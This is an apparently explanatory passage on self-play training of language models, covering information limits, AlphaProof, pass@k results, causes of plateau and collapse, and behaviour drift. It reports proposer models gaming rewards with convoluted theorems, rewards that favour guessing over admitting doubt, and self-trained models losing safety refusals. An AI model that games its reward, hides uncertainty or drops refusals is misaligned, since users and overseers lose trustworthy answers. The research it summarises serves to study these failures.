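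Later research supports the main conclusion, although these models are now old and current ones can probably check many more kinds of answer. Chen and colleagues rank verifiers by reliability, from proof checkers at the top to a model's unaided assessment of its own work at the bottom. They find that self-improvement has worked best with verifiers near the top, and that almost all new systems for revising answers use some outside signal.

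### Can computation add information?

Information theory seems to rule out learning much from one's own output. Let W be a fact about the world, X the text that a model learned from, and Y anything the model computes from X. The *data processing inequality* is

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one thing reveals about another. However the model produces Y, it can't reveal more about W than X did. If nobody has recorded how often a drug causes a rare reaction, a million invented patients won't reveal it.

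But similar reasoning suggests that AlphaZero learned almost nothing, since the rules of chess and the training algorithm both fit in a short program. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) resolves this by pointing out that the classical theory assumes unlimited computing power, which would let anyone who knew the rules of chess immediately work out the best move in every position. With limited computing power, finding good moves takes work, so a network that stores the results has gained something useful.

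They propose a measure of how much structure an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. Among all programs that run within a time limit, consider the program P that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to record what the program fails to predict about the data X. The *epiplexity* of the data is the length of the best program. Random digits have almost no epiplexity, because no program can predict them and a very short one can describe them as random. A simple repeating pattern also has very little, because a short program predicts all of it.

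Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with rows of 64 cells that are each on or off. A fixed rule updates each cell based on its own state and its two neighbours' states. They trained language models to predict the row after 48 updates:

- Rule 15 produces a simple repeating pattern, which the models learned quickly.
- Rule 30 produces rows that look random, and the models made no progress.
- Rule 54 produces a mixture of order and disorder, and the models kept improving with more training.

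The three rules are equally short and take the same amount of computation to run, but only rule 54 produced data with much to learn. How much a model can learn from self-generated data therefore depends on the process that generates it. Finzi and colleagues caution that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that what the model learns will help with any particular task.

They also argue that a model can learn skills that weren't used to produce its data. A mystery writer can choose the murderer first and then write the clues, while the reader has to infer the murderer from the clues. Agent Hospital's doctor agents likewise had to infer a disease, chosen in advance, from its symptoms. So in principle they could become better at diagnosis than the model that generated their patients, but only for diseases that the model describes correctly.

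A model can calculate some facts from others it has learned, as the invented diseases A and B from earlier show. Suppose a model has read in separate places how often the finding occurs with each disease and that A makes up 5% of cases. It can then calculate that a patient with the finding has a 14% chance of having A, even if no text states this. Training could then teach it to give that answer immediately. But if the model has no way to learn the 5% figure, which has to come from counting patients, it can't work out the answer by thinking for longer.

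Self-generated data is well suited to working out the consequences of known rules, as in Go, mathematics and much of programming. It can help a medical agent combine facts it already has, but the agent can learn new facts about patients only from data on real patients.

### AlphaProof and formal mathematics

Formal mathematics gives language models conditions close to AlphaGo Zero's, because a proof checker can verify every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean.

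AlphaProof, which DeepMind described in *Nature* in November 2025, was the closest transfer of AlphaGo Zero's method at the time. A neural network suggests the next step of a proof, a tree search explores possible continuations, and Lean rejects invalid steps. The network then trains on the proofs the search finds. AlphaProof started from human proofs, then practised on millions of problems that a language model had translated into Lean. Even a mistranslated problem could be useful practice, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statement.

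At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest of the competition. For the hardest problems, it generated many variants and trained on them before solving the original. A second system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 of 42 points, equivalent to a silver medal. They needed days of computation, while human contestants had nine hours.

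AlphaProof had an exact simulator, an exact score, and a search that improved on the network alone. It had no opponent and didn't start from random weights, which suggests that a system can do without both when it has the other three conditions and a large supply of problems.

Machine-checked AI mathematics has since gone much further. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). This shows what a model can achieve with a proof checker, but it isn't evidence for any particular training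 method.

A model could also invent its own theorems to prove. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, analyse a system in which a conjecturer proposes theorems and a prover tries to prove them. They treat theorems as points in a network and link those that are similarly difficult for every prover. They prove that the number of theorems the prover can handle grows exponentially with the number of rounds if any set of known theorems has enough links to theorems outside it. For example, a prover that started with 100 theorems and added 10% each round would have about 11,700 after 50 rounds.

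The result depends on idealised assumptions, and a prover could keep adding theorems without advancing mathematics, for example by proving endless variations on the same arithmetic problem. Chen and Li note that conjecturers in real systems tend to produce statements that are longer and more complicated but not deeper. They therefore propose favouring sets of theorems that have many different theorems within a few links.

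### New abilities or better reliability?

Training could teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or make it more consistent on problems it already solved sometimes. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning for language models has mostly done the second.

Their test uses *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model has a probability *q* of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

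1 − (1 − q)^k

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem in a single attempt (q = 1%) has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 independent attempts. A high pass@256 therefore shows that a model can solve a problem occasionally, even if it usually fails.

Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others. The table below shows the results.

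| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model became far more reliable, but it could solve a slightly narrower range of problems in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern in programming and problems that include images. On AIME 2024, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while a version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19. The base model also solved all 19 of those.

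Some of the base model's successes could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. To check, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's rarest successes on AIME and found at least one valid solution for five of the six problems where they could clearly judge the reasoning. Guessing also can't explain the programming results, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

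The evidence that training failed to expand the range of problems the model could solve is stronger than the evidence that it narrowed that range. After the first 150 steps, pass@256 had fallen by less than one point on both sets of problems, and one of the five other training algorithms tested raised it slightly. By contrast, a model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, solved more problems than its base model at every *k* tested.

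Yue and colleagues suggest that a model needs pretraining to earn any reward, but that pretraining also keeps it from producing anything far from its training text. Expert iteration partly addressed this problem by using search to explore moves beyond those the network rated most probable, whereas GRPO can only reinforce outputs the model samples.

Other researchers have replied that the training was too short or too narrow. NVIDIA's *ProRL* (2025) reports that after more than 2,000 training steps on a wide range of tasks, a model solved some problems that its base model could not solve regardless of the number of attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that introducing problems in a planned order, or curriculum, can take a model beyond its base model's abilities.

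A simple calculation shows why the order of training problems might matter. Suppose a problem requires three independent steps, and a model gets each one right 1% of the time. It will solve the problem once in a million attempts on average, so it would almost certainly fail a pass@256 test, and training on this problem alone would almost never produce a reward. But if the model first practises each step on easier problems until it succeeds half the time, it will solve the full problem in one attempt out of eight, and training will have created a new ability by making existing ones more reliable.

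The distinction is therefore partly a matter of degree. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even a program typing at random would eventually write a correct proof, given enough attempts. In an interview in The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*, the AI researcher Noam Brown says he thinks a model that had only ever seen a slow way to sort a list probably could not discover merge sort, a faster one. But if a model with broader training found merge sort even once, the gain in speed would be easy to detect, and training could build on that success.

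The results for most self-play systems don't show whether training created new abilities or made existing ones more reliable, because they are mainly average accuracy scores, which rise in both cases. Absolute Zero's gains look largely like better reliability, given the earlier comparison with the instruction-tuned model.

Better reliability is still very valuable for agents. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only 12% of the time, but at 99% per step it will succeed 82% of the time. If an action is irreversible, such as giving a patient a drug, an agent also can't make 256 attempts and keep the best one.

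## Why training loops plateau or collapse

R-Zero's average on mathematics tests rose for three rounds and fell in the fourth. When Li, He and colleagues (2026) continued the training to a fifth round in *R-Diverse*, the average dropped to 42.9, barely above the 42.6 the model scored before any training. Many training loops similarly plateau, meaning that further rounds bring no gain on independent tests, or collapse, meaning that the model loses ability or variety it already had.

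At least four things can make a training loop plateau or collapse. The model's answers may become consistent but wrong, the proposer may learn to write problems that earn reward but don't improve the model, the loop may run out of new material, or the range of problems and solutions may shrink. These causes often occur together but need different remedies.

### Agreement without truth

Suppose a model attempts a question ten times, giving the same wrong answer six times and the right answer four times. Training that treats the most common answer as correct will reward the wrong one. More attempts make this error more likely. If each attempt has a 60% chance of giving the wrong answer, that answer will win a majority vote 79% of the time with 15 attempts and 98% of the time with 101.

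A self-agreement reward has the same effect. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tests a version in which each attempt's reward is the share of attempts that give the same answer. The six wrong attempts get 0.6 each and the four right ones get 0.4. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of about +0.82 and −1.22, so the update makes the wrong answer more likely. If this continues until all ten attempts give the wrong answer, the average reward rises from 0.52 to 1 while accuracy falls from 40% to 0. Every attempt then gets the same reward, so the advantages are all zero and GRPO can't correct the model.

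The same process helps when the most common answer is right. Suppose a model chooses between two answers to each of 100 questions, and picks the right one 60% of the time on 70 questions and 40% of the time on the other 30. Its accuracy starts at 54%. If it settles on its most common answer to every question, accuracy will rise to 70% and stop there. This may be why self-agreement often works at first. Real training can end up well below such a ceiling, because an update based on one question also changes the answers to others.

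*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat et al., 2025) examines training of this kind. Wang, Li and colleagues list it in *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) among the studies whose gains stalled or reversed over many rounds, and Pu and colleagues cite it as evidence that models which reward themselves are unstable.

### What a data gate prevents

Pu and colleagues tested whether a better reward would prevent such failures or whether the choice of training problems mattered more. They used Qwen3-4B-Base both as a proposer, which wrote short Python programs, and as a solver, which predicted their output, much as in Absolute Zero's deduction tasks. The solver's reward depended on matching Python's output in some runs and on agreement among its own answers in others. The proposer's reward rose with the solver's failure rate, measured against either Python's output or the output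 the proposer claimed.

Another experiment compared training with and without a data gate. Like Absolute Zero's check, the gate accepts a program only if it runs and gives the same output twice. Without the gate, the system trains on any problem it can parse.

Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small language of 15 operators that they had designed. Every valid expression in it has exactly one whole-number answer, and the model could not have seen the language during pretraining. The table below shows accuracy in all seven configurations.

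| Data gate | Proposer's reward based on | Solver's reward based on | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Before training* | – | – | *0.14* | *0.53* |
| On | True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | True output | Self-agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Proposer's claim | Self-agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Proposer's claim | True output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
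| Off | True output | Self-agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Proposer's claim | Self-agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, the gate mattered far more than the reward. Replacing the true output with self-agreement in the reward lowered the solver's score by only four points while the gate was on. Without the gate, all four models fell from 14% to below 1%.

The models with a self-agreement reward collapsed as the ten-attempt example suggests. Within about 200 steps, the solver's attempts agreed almost perfectly and were almost all wrong. Surprisingly, the collapse was faster when the proposer's reward used Python's output. Pu and colleagues think this reward led the proposer to write cleaner problems, on which the solver's attempts could agree more easily.

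The other two Python models collapsed even though Python supplied the solver's reward. Without the gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on arbitrary details, such as the order in which Python stored a set. A reward for matching one of several possible outputs is close to random. That explains why the solver stopped learning, but it is less clear why it lost nearly all its initial accuracy.

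In the small language, which can't produce ambiguous programs, every problem had one answer, and a reward based on the true output prevented collapse even without a gate. With a self-agreement reward, the solver still got much worse. The small language gives weaker evidence that the gate helps a model improve, because each test had only 150 problems. The rise from 0.53 to about 0.60 is roughly ten more correct answers.

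Pu and colleagues then let some of the rejected programs through, using self-agreement for the solver and the proposer's own claims for the proposer. Admitting 5% of the bad programs lowered accuracy on test problems only slightly, from 0.674 to 0.668. But training had already started to go wrong, because the gap between how often the solver's attempts agreed and how often they were right grew from 0.16 to 0.44 on the training problems. Test accuracy was still 0.651 when 20% of the bad programs were admitted, but only 0.004 at 40%. A broader average that included other kinds of problem was 0.329 at 40%, slightly above its starting value, so anyone watching only that average would have missed the collapse.

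The 5% leak did more damage when it began after 150 clean steps. Accuracy stayed close to that of the strictly gated model until step 400, but by step 450 it was 0.420, compared with 0.674 for the gated model. At step 500, it was 0.481 against 0.686. Oddly, the same leak did little damage when it was present from the start, and the partial recovery suggests an unstable run. The result supports Pu and colleagues' conclusion that loosening the gate doesn't help a model that has stabilised, but it doesn't establish that late leaks are generally worse than early ones.

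AlphaGo Zero's 55% test also filtered training data, since it determined which network would generate the next games. But it measured how well a network played, while the Python gate checks whether a problem has a definite answer. AlphaGo Zero didn't need to check for a definite answer because the rules of Go give every finished game a winner. AlphaZero dropped the 55% test and still became superhuman, which suggests that testing performance matters less when every training example is valid.

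A language-model project could copy the 55% test by keeping a new version only if it beats the old one on questions with known answers. Comparing the versions by self-agreement instead would favor a collapsed model, because it almost always gives the same answer when asked the same question again.

### Problems that only look useful

A gate like this can reject problems with no definite answer, but not valid problems that aren't worth solving. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen et al., 2026) studies this difficulty in Lean, where a proof checker verifies every attempt exactly.

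One experiment used DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, to try to prove as many of 3,323 theorems as possible. In each round, the solver attempted every theorem eight times. For each theorem it had not yet proved, a proposer wrote a related but easier one, which the solver also attempted eight times. If a share *s* of those attempts succeeded, the proposer earned 1 − *s*. It earned nothing if all eight attempts failed or if the theorem it wrote was among the easiest 30% of the batch.

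With only this reward, the proposer started writing theorems with long "or" conclusions, such as "A or B or C or D". Fewer than 10% of the original theorems had an "or" in their conclusion, but the share rose above 80% among the generated ones, whose conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. An "or" statement is true if any of its parts is true, so the proposer could add parts to make a theorem more confusing while keeping it provable. The solver sometimes failed on these theorems, which earned the proposer reward, but practising on them did little to help the solver prove the original ones.

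Bailey and colleagues' remedy is a third copy of the model, the Guide, which judges the quality of each generated theorem:

score = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

Relevance to the unsolved theorem runs from 0 to 5 and the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem contains unnecessary assumptions and 0 otherwise. A theorem with a relevance of 4, a complexity of 1 and no unnecessary assumptions scores 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 out of a possible 8. A complexity of 3 or 4 makes the whole score 0. The system multiplies this score by the reward for difficulty, so a convoluted theorem gets no reward, however hard it is. With the Guide, conclusions containing "or" stayed about as common as in the original theorems.

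To estimate where each method would level off, Bailey and colleagues fitted this curve to its results:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the share of the original theorems that the solver has proved at least once after the model has generated C outputs, and R₀ is the share at the start. C_mid sets where the curve rises, B sets how steeply it rises, and A is the ceiling it approaches.

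The estimated ceiling was 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it. Bailey and colleagues are cautious about differences below 1.1 points, so the Guide's 1.6-point contribution looks real but small. The paper's headline figure, a ceiling 7% higher, compares the whole system with ordinary reinforcement learning on the original theorems. Most of that gain came from a proposer that worked towards unsolved theorems. When the proposer wrote theorems without being given an unsolved one, and without the Guide, the system did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning, although many of the theorems were suitably difficult. A proposer with no training of its own helped somewhat, but the solver soon learned to prove most of its theorems.

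After 6.3 million generated outputs, the 7-billion-parameter model had proved more of the theorems than DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter version could prove in four attempts each. The comparison favored the small model, which had generated about 1,900 outputs per theorem and had trained on those same theorems. The result therefore doesn't show that the small model would be better at proving new ones.

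Bailey and colleagues also helped the model judge which theorems were useful. During a long trial run, they repeatedly read the generated theorems, identified flaws and changed the Guide's instructions to penalise those flaws. They also fine-tuned the Guide on 2,048 examples from an OpenAI model so that it would format its scores correctly. The Guide stays frozen during training, and they expect that the hardest problems will require one that learns.

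The solver can cause a plateau too. When Bailey and colleagues trained it with CISPO, a relative of GRPO, its eight attempts at a theorem became nearly identical, so it proved most theorems either every time or never. The proposer earned no reward in either case, so it stopped learning, and the system did no better than CISPO alone. They avoided this by training the solver only on successful proofs of theorems it proved in at most half its attempts.

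### Nothing new to learn

A model can learn nothing from problems that are valid, sensible and correctly marked, because it has already learned what they contain. Under Pu and colleagues' strict gate, fewer than 1% of the proposer's problems entered the training set late in training. The solver improved quickly for about 160 steps and then more slowly, mostly by practising on old problems, until it stopped improving at about step 440.

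Wang and colleagues try to detect this point with a measure they call *learnable information gain*. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's questions and answers. They then measure how well it predicts the text of the next round:

gain = (average cost per token of the new round) − (average cost per token of the old round)

A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the small model gave it, so less likely tokens have higher surprisal. If surprisal averages 1.2 bits per token in the old round and 1.5 in the new one, the gain is 0.3. If the new round is just like the old one, the gain is 0.

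When the small model fits the old round perfectly, the gain equals

KL(p_new ‖ p_old) + H(p_new) − H(p_old)

The first term measures how different the two rounds are, and the rest measures how much less predictable the text has become. The word "learnable" is therefore too strong, since a round of random characters would have a very high gain. A round with new but more predictable text could have a gain of zero. The measure detects novelty, which is useful only if other checks filter out nonsense.

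Wang and colleagues ran six systems for 15 rounds each, starting from Qwen3-4B-Base. All six improved and then got worse. The table below shows accuracy on held-out mathematics problems for four of them. The "plain loop" has a questioner and a solver but no special method for choosing questions.

| System | Best round | Accuracy in best round | Accuracy where low gain would stop training | Accuracy in round 15 |
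|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 4 | 43.0% | 43.0% | 28.9% |
| Absolute Zero | 9 | 48.3% | 47.2% | 41.6% |
| R-Zero | 9 | 48.7% | 47.9% | 44.3% |
| R-Diverse | 8 | 49.9% | 48.4% | 45.5% |

Wang and colleagues at first identify the run that peaked in round 4 as R-Zero, but elsewhere they call it the plain loop and list R-Zero separately. They also say the plain loop checked answers against known ones. If so, wrong pseudo-labels can't explain its decline.

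In the plain loop, the gain reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. From round 4 to round 15, the share of problems the model solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 75.4% to 55.6%, and the average number of different correct solutions per problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4. Wang and colleagues explain that once the data contains nothing new, training mainly strengthens what the model already tends to write, and less common correct methods disappear.

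A simple remedy is to stop training early. One rule ends training when the gain per round stays below a tenth of the first round's gain for two rounds. Across six systems, the checkpoints chosen by this rule averaged 46.3% accuracy, compared with 39.0% in round 15. The usual method, stopping when the model no longer improves on held-out questions, did slightly better at 47.0%, but it requires questions with known answers.

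Stopping training preserves what the model has learned but adds nothing to it. Wang and colleagues therefore continued training on problems from public collections, choosing ones that differed from the previous round's and resembled those the model got wrong. This raised their own system's average on seven mathematics tests from 53.6 to 55.7.

Among other changes, the position paper *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) proposes increasing the model's capacity as training proceeds, by adding parameters, using more of the existing ones or allowing longer reasoning. If a problem takes 5,000 tokens to solve and the model must stop after 2,000, it will fail even if its reasoning is sound, and more training under the same limit may not help.

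Liu and colleagues also recommend seeking outside information. The proposer would examine the solver's failures, search for relevant documents and write problems that require them. A fixed collection of documents is less useful because it may be too hard for the model at first and too familiar later. They recommend using the improved solver to update the proposer and the verifier so that neither falls behind.

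They have not tested this programme. Their small experiments use epiplexity, the measure of learnable structure from the previous section, to study problems like Absolute Zero's. Over repeated rounds of self-play, the structure in the problems fluctuated sharply instead of rising. Larger solvers found more structure in the same data up to a point, then less, apparently because the largest models memorised the data. Increasing the solver's size could therefore reduce how much structure it learns if the problems don't also improve. The evidence for using outside information is stronger. For example, SPICE scored higher with documents than without them.

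### Loss of variety

*AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) describes model collapse, which can occur when each generation of a model trains on the previous generation's output. Rare material disappears first. If 1% of a model's output concerns a rare disease, a sample of 100 outputs has a 37% chance of not mentioning the disease. A model trained only on a sample that omits the disease would never mention it, and neither would its successors.

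A simplified calculation shows how the losses add up. Let D be the probability that two examples picked at random are of different kinds. Suppose each generation trains on N samples from the previous one and reproduces their frequencies exactly. The expected variety after *t* generations is

D_t = D₀ · (1 − 1/N)^t

With N = 100, only 37% of the original variety remains after 100 generations, even though no generation has made an error in copying.

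Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers can keep the real data and add each generation's output to it. In the simplified calculation, if each generation adds 100 samples to a collection that began with 100 real examples, the expected variety never falls below about 99% of its original value. Each new batch is a smaller share of the collection than the last, so its sampling errors matter less.

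This is a good reply for models that train on internet text, but it is less useful for a "zero data" project, which has no real problems to keep. Self-play also does more than copy the model's outputs. A verifier can remove errors, which slows the damage, but rewards can favour the most common kinds of output and make variety shrink faster.

Li and colleagues found that R-Zero's questions became more repetitive even as its repetition penalty fell. They had GPT-4o compare new questions with the most similar ones from earlier rounds, and the share it judged equivalent rose from 71% to 84%. The penalty did not capture this because it compares questions only within a batch, so the proposer can return to old ones, and because it compares only their wording. A question about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits can share few words with one about the wheels of cars and motorcycles, even though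 both lead to the same pair of equations.

R-Diverse, their alternative, has another model translate each question into a short program that would solve it. The system then compares the programs, which reveals whether two questions require the same method. It also remembers questions from earlier rounds and applies this penalty:

penalty = ½ · max(0, highest similarity − 0.5) + ½ · max(0, average similarity − 0.25)

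A question with a similarity of 0.9 to one old question and an average similarity of 0.35 to all of them receives a penalty of 0.25, which is half the largest reward for difficulty. Old questions also make up 30% of the solver's training set.

With these changes, the 4-billion-parameter model improved for all five rounds, reaching an average of 52.6 in mathematics. The share of repeated questions fell only from 59% to 53%. Removing the memory lowered the average to 49.6, and comparing wording instead of programs lowered it to 50.5.

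Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, measured the variety of generated questions by topic. He divided about 12,500 existing mathematics problems into 128 groups and assigned each generated question to the closest group. The untrained model's questions covered 89 groups, but R-Zero's covered only 65. One group had 951 questions, nearly all of which asked for the smallest *n* that makes one polynomial divisible by another.

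Mishra's system, Prism, multiplies the proposer's reward for difficulty by

1 + 5 · e^(−n/n̄)

where *n* is the recent number of questions in the group and n̄ is the average for all groups. The multiplier is 6 for a group with no recent questions and about 2.8 for an average one. Prism also starts each round's proposer from the latest solver. Its questions covered 107 groups.

Prism improved variety much more than accuracy. On MATH-500, it scored 81.0% and R-Zero scored 79.6%, a difference of about seven of the 500 problems. Its lead was larger on some harder tests. When Mishra increased the 5 in the formula to 8, the MATH-500 score fell to 78.8%, perhaps because too much emphasis on variety led the proposer to generate worse questions on obscure topics.

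A small amount of human data can also keep the questions varied. R-Few, the system in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, uses 1% or 5% of 232,000 question-answer pairs collected from the web. The proposer receives zero to five of these examples before writing each question. The solver trains on the human and generated questions that it answers correctly between 30% and 70% of the time. The table below shows average scores on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning.

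| Training | Human examples | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 0 | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | About 2,300 | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | About 11,600 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 232,000 | 54.3 | 56.0 |

With the larger model, R-Few slightly outscored a system that had used 20 times as many human examples, but with the smaller model it remained well behind. The comparison with R-Zero doesn't isolate the effect of showing examples to the proposer, because R-Few's solver also trained on the human questions. Documents may help in the same way as human examples, since SPICE scored 51.4 with the smaller model and 55.4 with the larger one.

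### Weighing the explanations

Several of these groups give different explanations for R-Zero's decline: the pseudo-labels became less accurate, the questions became more repetitive, the questions covered fewer topics, or each round added less that was new. These explanations may all be true, so observing one of these changes during a decline doesn't show that it was the main cause.

Experiments that change one part of the loop are more informative. R-Diverse adds variety but still treats the solver's most common answer as correct, and it improved for two rounds after R-Zero had peaked. Wrong pseudo-labels alone therefore don't explain R-Zero's early decline. Repetition isn't the whole explanation either, because greater variety seems only to delay the decline. In Wang and colleagues' longer test, R-Diverse peaked in round 8 and had lost 4.4 points by round 15.

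Pu and colleagues argue that the data gate, not the reward, determines whether self-play remains stable. Their Python results strongly support this explanation for sudden collapse, but it is less convincing for plateaus, because their strictly gated models also stopped improving. In Bailey and colleagues' experiments, the proof checker verified every successful attempt, yet the proposer still filled the training set with useless theorems. Invalid problems seem to be the main danger early on, but a loop that avoids them will eventually need better problems or information from outside.

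Most of the evidence comes from models with 4 to 8 billion parameters that practise mathematics or writing short programs. Wang and colleagues found the same rise and fall in Llama-3.1-8B, whose accuracy dropped from 45.2% to 37.8%, and in a programming test, where Qwen3-4B's score dropped from 59.1% to 51.7%. Larger models may decline later or less steeply, because they may write more varied problems and recognise more of their own mistakes, but none of these experiments tests that.

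The remedies may also be harder to apply to agents. Running a program twice is a quick way to check whether it has a definite output. Repetition may not show whether a medical case is sound when a language model plays the patient, because the model may word its replies differently each time even when the case is sound, and may reply consistently even when two diagnoses fit equally well. A gate for such cases would have to check whether the symptoms and test results support only one diagnosis, which requires much of the medical skill the agent is supposed to learn.

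## How behaviour and values drift

*Drift* is a change in behaviour that the training reward doesn't measure and nobody chose. A drifting model may keep improving on every test its developers run, whereas a collapsing model gets worse at something they want, and a good test will reveal the loss. Suppose a doctor agent's diagnostic accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, while the share of doubtful cases in which it admits its doubt falls from 70% to 20%. If the reward depends only on the diagnosis, the training charts will show only the rise in accuracy.

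### Why drift matters less in Go

AlphaGo Zero also ended up behaving in ways that nobody chose, and nobody minded. The argument that language models are different has four premises:

1. People want a Go program to win, and the reward measures exactly that. An unusual move is therefore harmless, a discovery, or a mistake that costs games.
2. In language and medicine, people also want honesty, caution, intelligible explanations and refusal of harmful requests, and most rewards leave these out.
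3. Training on a reward changes behaviour that the reward leaves out.
4. These changes are usually for the worse.

The first premise is true of a program that only has to win matches. A program that teaches Go would also have to explain its moves, and winning doesn't measure how well it explains them.

The second is true of most of the systems described so far, whose rewards check a number, a program's output or a diagnosis. But developers write the rewards and can add to them. A reward for right answers also encourages some honesty, since an invented answer usually earns nothing, but it doesn't reward admitting ignorance. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 on average, and "I don't know" earns 0.

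That example also supports the third premise, because training will discourage any quality that lowers reward. Qualities that don't lower it can change too. The same weights produce all of a model's behaviour, so practice on mathematics may alter how it answers a request for a poison recipe. Experiments are needed to measure how much this happens.

The fourth premise is the weakest. One argument for it is that developers have already tuned the qualities they care about, so a model that refuses 99% of harmful requests has little room to improve and a lot of room to get worse. But drift can go either way, and it also happens when people direct the training. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave a psychological questionnaire to two versions of Llama 3.1 70B. The version that Meta had tuned using human preferences described the world as less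 good, less safe and less alive than the untuned version did, a change that presumably nobody at Meta intended.

### Words that lose their human meaning

Some of the earliest evidence of drift comes from "Deal or No Deal", a 2017 paper by Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook. It introduced a game of the same name in which two players divide books, hats and balls. The researchers trained a model on negotiations between people, then had it negotiate with a copy of itself for points. When both copies learned, their messages diverged from human language. Only the final division earned points, so a phrase could mean whatever the two copies treated it as meaning.

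Lewis and colleagues responded by letting only one copy of the model learn and mixing in further training on human dialogues. The first measure means the opponent no longer improves with the learner, and the second requires human data.

In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) trained one agent to translate French into English and a second to translate that English into German. The main reward depended only on the German, which improved while the English drifted away from normal usage. To counter this, they added rewards for the English itself. A reward for fluency preserved the grammar, but fluent sentences could still have the wrong meaning. The best results came from also rewarding English that matched a picture of the scene, but this reward requires images with human captions.

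Where no such data exists, a language model could grade honesty or clarity. But an agent can learn to exploit the grader's biases about length, formatting or tone. Yu and colleagues reduced this problem by supplying written criteria, but did not eliminate it.

Today's models start with much better English, so changes may be harder to notice. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes how the language of LLaMA-2 became more regular and its range of constructions narrowed over successive generations. Filtering the text for quality halved the speed of this change. At the fitted rates, 95% of the change would take 17 generations without the filter and about 33 with it.

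### Penalties for leaving the original model

A common safeguard is the penalty that GRPO uses to keep a model close to a reference copy. Like the penalty in the Diplomacy agent Diplodocus, it is a constant, here called β, times KL, the measure of how far apart two policies are. If training balanced reward against this penalty perfectly, the probability of each answer *y* would be proportional to

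π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

where π_ref is the reference model and r(y) is the answer's reward. Two answers with the same reward therefore keep their original odds, however much they differ in tone or honesty. The penalty protects qualities that cost no reward, but gives less protection to those that do. Suppose the original model includes a safety warning in 90% of its answers, and leaving it out earns 0.1 more. With β = 0.1, the share of answers without a warning rises from 10% to 23%. With β = 0.02, it rises to 94%. A larger β preserves more of the warnings, but it also holds back the improvements that the reward is meant to produce.

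Drift also depends on which reference model the KL penalty uses. In Wang and colleagues' method, based on learnable information gain, the penalty compares the model with its state at the start of the current round, so small changes can add up. For two bell curves of equal width, KL grows with the square of the distance between their centres. Ten equal steps in the same direction, each with a KL of 0.01, therefore lead to a KL of 1 from the original, even though the KL measured in each round is only 0.01. A fixed reference would prevent this, but would also limit how much the model could learn over many rounds.

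### When training changes the weights

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) looked for drift in agents that change their weights, stored memories, tools or workflows.

To study the effects of changes to the weights, Shao and colleagues compared published models before and after self-training. The Absolute Zero models all became less likely to respond safely to harmful requests, although their self-training used only Python problems. When the researchers repeated the training for 200 steps and tested the models every ten steps, safety declined gradually. SEAgent, which operates a computer, stopped refusing some harmful instructions and stopped avoiding phishing sites.

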